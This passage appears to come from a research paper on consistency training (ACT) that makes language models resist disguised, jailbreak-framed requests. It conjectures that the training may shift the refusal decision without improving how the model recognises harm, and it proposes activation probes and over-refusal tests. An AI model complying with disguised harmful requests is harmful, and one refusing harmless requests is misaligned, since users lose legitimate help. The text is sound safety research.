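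Shah and colleagues apply ACT's loss at those template tokens. If their reasoning models are organised like the Llama models, ACT may teach them to copy the state that precedes a refusal without teaching them to recognise the disguised request as harmful. When the wrapper comes first, Irpan and colleagues' longer suffix can include the end of the request, which may help explain why their Gemma models kept answering harmless requests. This is only a conjecture, because the Llama models are older and do not reason before they answer, and because a state that clusters by refusal may also contain information about harm.

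Researchers could test the conjecture by measuring signs of harmfulness in the model's activations at the end of disguised requests, before and after ACT. If these signs grew stronger, the model would have become better at recognising harm. If only the states at the template tokens changed, the training would have acted mainly on the decision to refuse. Researchers could then give the same model harmless requests in jailbreak framings to see whether the training makes it refuse too much.
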